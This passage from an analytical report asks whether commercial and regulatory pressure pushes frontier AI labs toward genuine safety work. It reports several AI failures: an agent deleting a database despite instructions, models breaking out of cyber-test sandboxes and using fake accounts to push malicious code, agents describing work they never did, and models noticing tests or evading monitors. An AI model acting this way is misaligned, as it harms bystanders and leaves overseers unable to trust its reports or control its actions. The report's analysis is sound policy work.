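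By this report's definitions, the pledge worked mainly as safety marketing, although the team did publish real research. Outsiders could not check the promise, because OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had or who was using it. The pledge was also less generous than it sounded, because the 20% applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total, and spreading it over four years would make each year's allocation smaller still.

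Anthropic's best-known promise, made in 2023, was to pause training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. This was a commitment about conduct rather than resources. In February 2026, Time reported that Anthropic had dropped the promise because it saw little benefit in stopping alone while competitors carried on. That argument may well be right, but people who distrust market incentives expected a lab to make it.

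### Contracts and insurance

In 2025, Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a working database despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser and colleagues list the incident among recent failures of AI agents. When a lab's model causes such a loss, the lab's contract usually limits what it will pay. The standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic used in 2025 did not promise accurate results, and they generally capped each company's liability at what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. OpenAI's consumer terms also made users responsible for checking the output, with human review where appropriate.

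Suppose, with invented figures, that a business pays $50,000 a year for an AI model and an agent built on it destroys records worth $2 million. Under such a cap, the lab would owe at most $50,000, so its share of the cost, *f*, would be at most 2.5%. Large customers may negotiate better terms, and people outside the contract can still sue the lab. The lab also still has some reason to prevent the loss because, as in Tsoy's model, customers will pay more for an AI that makes fewer expensive mistakes.

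Both labs did accept one important risk by promising to defend business customers against claims that their services infringed copyright. Corporate lawyers already worried about copyright suits, and the promise made the products easier to sell. It did not require the labs to guarantee that any answer was correct. Like Mercedes with Drive Pilot, the labs accepted liability only within limits they had chosen.

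Insurance could add to the pressure on the labs, but it might also reduce it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that an insured company has less reason to be careful because someone else pays for its accidents. An insurer can offset this by charging risky companies more, inspecting them, or refusing cover until they improve. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, expects insurance to add little when a product does minor harm to its buyers, because they already punish the seller. It could help much more with catastrophes that harm people who never bought anything.

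Trout sees several reasons for labs to underinvest in preventing catastrophes. A lab has no financial reason to worry about harm beyond what its assets could pay for. Safety research is expensive at the outset, and competitors benefit from the results. A disaster at one lab would also damage the reputation of the others, as Three Mile Island damaged the whole nuclear industry's, but each lab counts only its own losses. Trout does not think insurers would correct this on their own, and proposes a law requiring the major developers to buy catastrophe cover, ideally from a specialist insurer they own together. The law would also forbid each lab to insure itself through a subsidiary.

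Insurers have been moving to exclude such risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude claims arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a much broader exclusion for other kinds of policy. These clauses mostly affect businesses that use AI. A business that can't insure an agent may demand better terms or a safer model from the lab, or it may go without cover.

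The labs have had trouble buying enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one source put the figure much lower. OpenAI had also discussed setting up its own insurance subsidiary, the arrangement that Trout would forbid. A lab that insures itself still bears its own losses, up to what it can pay, but no outside insurer inspects it.

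Investors may also end up paying. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk warnings in Anthropic's prospectus run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Nolan notes that they range from human extinction to the Pentagon and Dario Amodei's reputation. Such candour is the opposite of safety marketing, but it isn't safety work either. Warning shareholders about a danger makes a company harder to sue for hiding it but doesn't reduce the danger.

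### The laws they have backed

The labs have asked legislators for different things. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In April 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield developers from liability for certain disasters, including those that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people. A developer would be protected if it had published its safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill.

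OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill is evidence against premise 3, whatever happened to the bill. A published report can be useful safety work, but under this bill, publishing one would have helped protect a lab from the largest claims it could face. Ordinary negligence would no longer have been enough to make it liable for those claims. The lab's incentive to prevent a disaster would then have depended more on its reputation and conscience.

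On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Model evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the provision on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

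Rewriting the passage on state laws would leave the court test in place. The California DMV could bar Waymo's cars from freeways by its own order, but under the leaked draft the government would first have to prove in court that catastrophe was imminent. A court might protect a lab from an arbitrary official, which is a reasonable aim. But officials would often need to act while the evidence was still uncertain, so they would not stop many releases under this test.

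### Break-ins during safety tests

The labs' nearest equivalent to the Tempe crash happened during safety tests. In a cybersecurity evaluation, testers ask a model to attack a simulated network to learn how dangerous it might be if misused. They usually switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during three of these tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet.

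Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for other cases. It had found the first three by searching about 141,000 test records. In August, while collecting records for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, it discovered a set that the search had missed. These showed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found nothing else as serious.

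The wider search was safety work because it produced evidence about how often the problem occurred, and METR's involvement gave outsiders some chance to check that evidence. It also shows the value of an outside reviewer, since Anthropic found the January break-in while preparing material for METR, after overlooking it for about seven months.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the accident to a failure of operational security and two problems in the models. The models reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they would do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both problems in the documents it publishes with new models but, like Uber, had not treated a known weakness as urgent enough to prevent an accident.

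A separate incident is harder to blame on a faulty set-up, because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for the test. The model was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests.

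In tests with a deliberately weakened barrier around the model, Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside its permitted area in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This looks like a reduction in risk that others can check.

However, the models may detect that they are being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether better training or awareness of being tested explained the improvement in models newer than Mythos 5. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. As with Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, a good result might not carry over to ordinary use.

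Meta and Google, like Anthropic, confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). The problem was therefore not limited to one lab or one badly configured test. These admissions are much weaker evidence of safety work than Anthropic's search, because confirming a break-in does nothing to prevent another.

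Customer demand explains little of this response. Most of the victims were bystanders, and Anthropic's sales kept growing. The company had other reasons to investigate, including its stated mission, its coming share sale and the prospect of questions from officials. It may well not have done the safety work that followed if the break-ins had not happened, but the pressure to do it probably came from outside the market.

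By mid-October 2026, the European Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. Since August, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

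If Anthropic's third-quarter revenue continued for a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, or 11 days of sales. A restriction on selling its models in Europe could cost far more, and would be the first real test of how a frontier lab behaves when a regulator stalls its deployment. But some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of model testing. If they are right, the Commission might have no power over a lab whose model hacks a company during a test, though it could penalise the lab if the same thing happened after release.

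## Whether the record predicts what frontier labs will do

If the European Commission restricts the sale of a model, a frontier lab will face the kind of regulator that took Cruise's cars off the road. Cruise did some safety work and then closed. Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it looked for a fix. Tesla renamed its software when it was threatened with a suspension of sales. To guess which of these companies a lab would resemble, we need to know what the ones that did safety work had in common.

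### When pressure led to safety work

Developers seem to have done more safety work when these conditions held:

1. People could trace the harm to the product.
2. Someone outside the company checked how the product performed.
3. A gatekeeper could stop its use.
4. The company had enough money to wait.
5. The company could not easily make someone else pay for the harm.

Waymo's robotaxi business met all five. Tesla's Autopilot did badly on two, because drivers carried most of the liability for years and Tesla withheld crash details.

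Some safety work happened without all of these conditions. No regulator stopped the sale of CT scanners, but manufacturers cut the radiation dose because hospitals wanted it lower and could read it on the machine. Rejected borrowers can rarely tell that a model discriminates, but large lenders looked for discrimination because examiners could compare approval rates. Money mainly affected how long the work lasted.

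Outside checking is the only condition present in every case with good evidence of safety work. This is partly an artefact, since a company that reduces harm unobserved leaves little evidence. But outside checking probably also matters in its own right, because without it companies can substitute safety marketing for safety work.

Frontier models have at least three kinds of use, and the conditions hold to different degrees in each:

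| Condition | Chatbots for the public | Agents inside companies | Models used only within the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can trace the harm | Often not, if it builds up slowly | Usually, from the agent's records | Only if the lab or a victim investigates |
| Outsiders check performance | A little, but labs hold the conversations | Customers do, for their own tasks | Rarely |
| A gatekeeper can stop the use | Courts and some regulators | The customer, and some regulators | Probably nobody |
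| The lab can afford to wait | It has the cash but fears its rivals | It has the cash but fears its rivals | It has the cash but fears its rivals |
| Liability is hard to move | Uncertain | No, because contracts cap it | Yes, because there is no customer to take it |

AI agents used inside companies most resemble the three sectors. When an agent refunds the wrong amount, the company using it can find the mistake in its records and switch the agent off. However, the company cares mostly about its own losses. If the agent damages someone else's computer, the company may never hear about it.

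A lab that uses a model only internally is in effect its own customer, and if it spends heavily on that use, it wants results it can trust. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), and some researchers use $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

Frontier agents don't always produce reliable research. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck 2026) describes a test in which nine of them each wrote 15 follow-ups to scientific papers, on questions that scientists at American national laboratories had chosen from their own unpublished plans. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. A lab that relied on such papers would waste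 its own money, so it has a strong reason to fix these failures. It has much less reason to prevent harm to people outside the lab, who have no contract with it and may not know that the model exists.

### Failures that buyers cannot see

Even if labs respond to pressure, premise 4 requires their work to address the failures that matter most. Akash, a reader replying to Aschenbrenner, doubted that it would. Akash agreed that labs have a commercial interest in safety but expected the market to reward systems that *appear* to do what users want. Such a system might not actually do what users want, or might stop doing so as it becomes more powerful.

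Akash expected labs to spend a lot on avoiding embarrassments like Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in long conversations. Much of this work would involve training models on people's ratings of their answers, and Akash doubted that the improvement would carry over to stronger systems. Akash also expected customers to give labs little reason to study models that deceive their developers. Akash therefore thought that research with no commercial benefit would be the most neglected, and wanted it to get more attention.

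Holden Karnofsky makes a similar objection with an invented story in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, published on Cold Takes. Companies sell customer service AIs that sometimes give false information or insult people. The companies train the bad behaviour away, and some observers celebrate that the market has taken care of safety. Later, more capable AIs fake research data and steal money. The companies use the same kind of training, and reported incidents plummet. One executive extrapolates from the decline that a large enough model will never cause an incident. A colleague replies that the AIs may just have become better at not getting caught.

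Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times while hiding his drug use. He also describes a King Lear problem, where a model that behaves well while people control it might behave differently once they don't, just as two of Lear's daughters flattered him until he gave up the throne and then turned on him.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab's monitors catch half of a model's harmful acts. They catch 100 in a month, so the true number is about 200. After retraining, they catch 10 a month. If they still catch half, the true number has fallen to 20. But if the model has learned to avoid the monitors, and they now catch only 5%, the true number is still 200. The lab sees the same drop in both cases, and customers who know only what the monitors catch will be equally satisfied.

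This problem barely arose in driving, radiology or credit. Many failures there went unnoticed, but only because people did not look or a company kept quiet, so better measurement was enough to find them. A frontier model might behave more carefully when a researcher is watching, which a program that reads mammograms does not do, because recent models often reason about whether they are being tested. This is probably the most important difference between the labs and the earlier developers for premise 5.

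Karnofsky concedes that the case for worrying about hidden goals is far from conclusive. The objection shows only that customer satisfaction is poor evidence against hidden goals, not that any model has them.

### Whether officials or earlier tests would catch them

Another reader replied that Aschenbrenner was counting on officials as well as customers, and that officials could use tests that are harder to fool than an ordinary user.

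The record offers some support for this. California barred Waymo from freeways before its cars had hurt anyone there, and no passenger had asked for the ban. But Aschenbrenner also expected gatekeepers to insist on clear evidence, and they allowed robotaxis and radiology software into use on much weaker evidence.

Aschenbrenner could fairly answer that a 10% chance of destroying humanity would alarm people far more than a misread scan. But the officials would have to believe that estimate, and if models can hide their failures, the evidence for it would probably be ambiguous.

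Narayanan and Kapoor reply differently in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that a system has to perform reliably in minor roles before anyone trusts it with important ones. They imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. They regard deception as an engineering problem, which developers can address by examining the inside of a model, using other AI systems to detect deception, and relying on defences outside the model, such as better computer security.

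Companies do often extend trust gradually. Waymo kept operators in its cars for years, and hospitals still use AI mainly to assist radiologists. But good results in one setting can mislead. The same essay also describes a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so in testing it was partly relying on diagnoses doctors had already made.

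Hospitals could discover the error by counting sepsis patients, but nobody can count the models that behave well only until they have a better opportunity to misbehave. For that failure, the reply depends on how well developers can inspect a model's internals. Labs may also skip the minor roles and use a new model to help build its successor before selling it to anyone, which may be one of the most consequential jobs an AI can have.

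Narayanan and Kapoor have since paid more attention to that possibility. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

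Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found a similar weakness. They tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

If the chasm persists, companies will keep people in charge of open-ended work for longer, which leaves more time to find hidden failures. But a persistent chasm also strengthens Akash's objection. Models improve fastest where success is easy to check, and it is hard to check whether a model would be safe in a situation nobody has tested. Commercial pressure could make agents excellent at handling refunds while doing little to make them safe in untested situations.

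Kapoor and colleagues want a range of defences rather than reliance on the model being safe, and they call society's resilience the most neglected of these defences. Resilience includes protecting power grids and other infrastructure against attack, which mostly benefits people who buy nothing from the lab. Labs therefore have little commercial reason to pay for it.

### Social media and harm that is hard to trace

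Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a case that went worse than self-driving. The algorithms that choose what people see are a kind of AI, and TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely on them more. Companies arguably neglected safety, and regulators were slow to act. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whether the car was at fault, and its maker's reputation suffers at once. A teenager's depression, by contrast, can have many causes, and researchers still disagree about how much social media contributes.

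Since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, courts have applied much of the pressure that customers did not. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers challenged the platforms' design, including endless scrolling and autoplaying videos. Meta and Google replied that there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness, but the jury only had to decide whether her compulsive use was a substantial factor in her own difficulties.

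A New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million the day before. In August the judge added $567 million and ordered safety measures, including limits on AI chatbots and a cap of 90 hours a month for users under 18, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026).

Later that month, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from American states and territories. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta guaranteed $12 billion and agreed to restrict teenagers' use at night, hide "like" counts from them by default and check users' ages. It admitted no wrongdoing. Meta will pay about $5 billion more, and tighten its limits on teenagers, if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations.

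The harm was hard to trace, which delayed the pressure but did not prevent it. The woman in Los Angeles won her case about 14 years after she first used YouTube, and Meta has appealed. If chatbots harm people as gradually, labs could also sell them for many years before having to respond. The delay might be shorter now that lawyers can copy a successful argument about design.

Meta's conditional promise resembles Anthropic's position that it will not slow down alone. Both companies will accept stricter limits if their rivals do, which suggests that a rule binding every lab could produce safety work that none of them would do by itself. But *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its competitors. TikTok then made a similar deal with Alabama, which will receive $116.2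 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle. A state that stands to receive more money may press for an agreement whether or not its terms protect anyone.

It will also be hard to tell whether the changes work. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data, but an expert quoted by Bansal and Hendrix expects that the states will have to keep the reports confidential. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) describes a similar loss of information in the private lawsuits. Courts chose a few test cases to learn how juries would value thousands of others, but companies have settled most of the test cases, often on secret terms. A lab or an insurer trying to estimate the cost of a harmful chatbot therefore has few verdicts to learn from.

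### Limits of the comparison

Driving, radiology and credit all have gatekeepers, so they are unusually favourable cases for the optimistic argument. If vendors in these fields could still avoid expensive trials and lenders could still reject fairer models, labs under weaker supervision will probably do similar things. But many people at frontier labs worry about catastrophe for reasons unrelated to sales, and they may do safety work that no customer or regulator asks for. The history of carmakers and lenders would not predict that work.

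The sample is also very small. Five conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and the evidence comes from about a dozen companies and industries.

Companies that failed left fewer records. We know what Uber changed after Tempe largely because a federal agency investigated a death. A start-up that did excellent safety work, ran out of money and closed would have left little trace, unless its founder wrote about it as Starsky's did. If careful companies failed more often than careless ones, looking mainly at the survivors makes the market seem to reward safety more than it does.

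The labs also face less pressure than self-driving car developers to solve the hard problems. A self-driving car can kill someone on its first trip, so its developer has to deal with that danger before selling many rides. A lab can earn billions from uses where mistakes do little harm and leave the more dangerous uses for later, so the revenue it gives up by waiting may never be large enough to force it to solve those problems.

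Narayanan and Kapoor explain that self-driving took over two decades partly because developers had to make each expansion safe before they could collect more data. Labs also benefit from learning much faster, through millions of low-stakes mistakes. This helps with dangerous work only if the failures there resemble the low-stakes ones, an assumption made in premise 4.

The record therefore predicts fairly well how labs will treat agents inside companies, and less well how they will treat chatbots. It is very little help in predicting how they will treat models used only within the lab, where neither a customer nor a regulator is likely to see a failure in time.

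### Predictions that could fail

If this reading is right, the following predictions should mostly come true. The percentages are rough judgements.

1. Labs will fix failures that customers can see. By the end of 2027, the five best models will average at least 95% on Google's *Humanity's First Exam* when they have to be right consistently, up from 85.8% in November 2026 (80%). A lower average would refute this.
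2. Labs will keep moving liability for agents to their customers. At the end of 2027, the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic will still cap what they pay for an agent's ordinary mistakes at no more than twice a customer's yearly fees (85%). The prediction fails if either company offers all its business customers a higher cap.
3. Companies will study the errors that buyers complain about more than slow harm to users. If someone repeats the count of company and university papers for 2026 and 2027, companies will again have written a larger share of the papers on accuracy than of those on persuasion, flattery and addiction (85%). Equal or reversed shares would refute this.
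4. A gatekeeper will get results. If the European Commission restricts the sale of a frontier model before the end of 2028, the lab will make a technical change within six months that an outside evaluator can test (70%). The prediction fails if the lab leaves the European market, or returns to it after changing only its contracts or its wording.
5. Models inside the lab will remain without a gatekeeper. Through 2028, no frontier lab will voluntarily give an outside body the power to stop its own staff from using a new model (90%). A single lab that did so would refute this, and would be good evidence that labs do safety work that the market does not demand.
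6. Customers will not be the ones to discover hidden failures. The next time a frontier lab confirms that a released model was concealing harmful behaviour in ordinary use, its own staff, outside researchers or officials will have found the problem (75%). If a paying customer finds it first, buyers can see more than Akash and Karnofsky expect.
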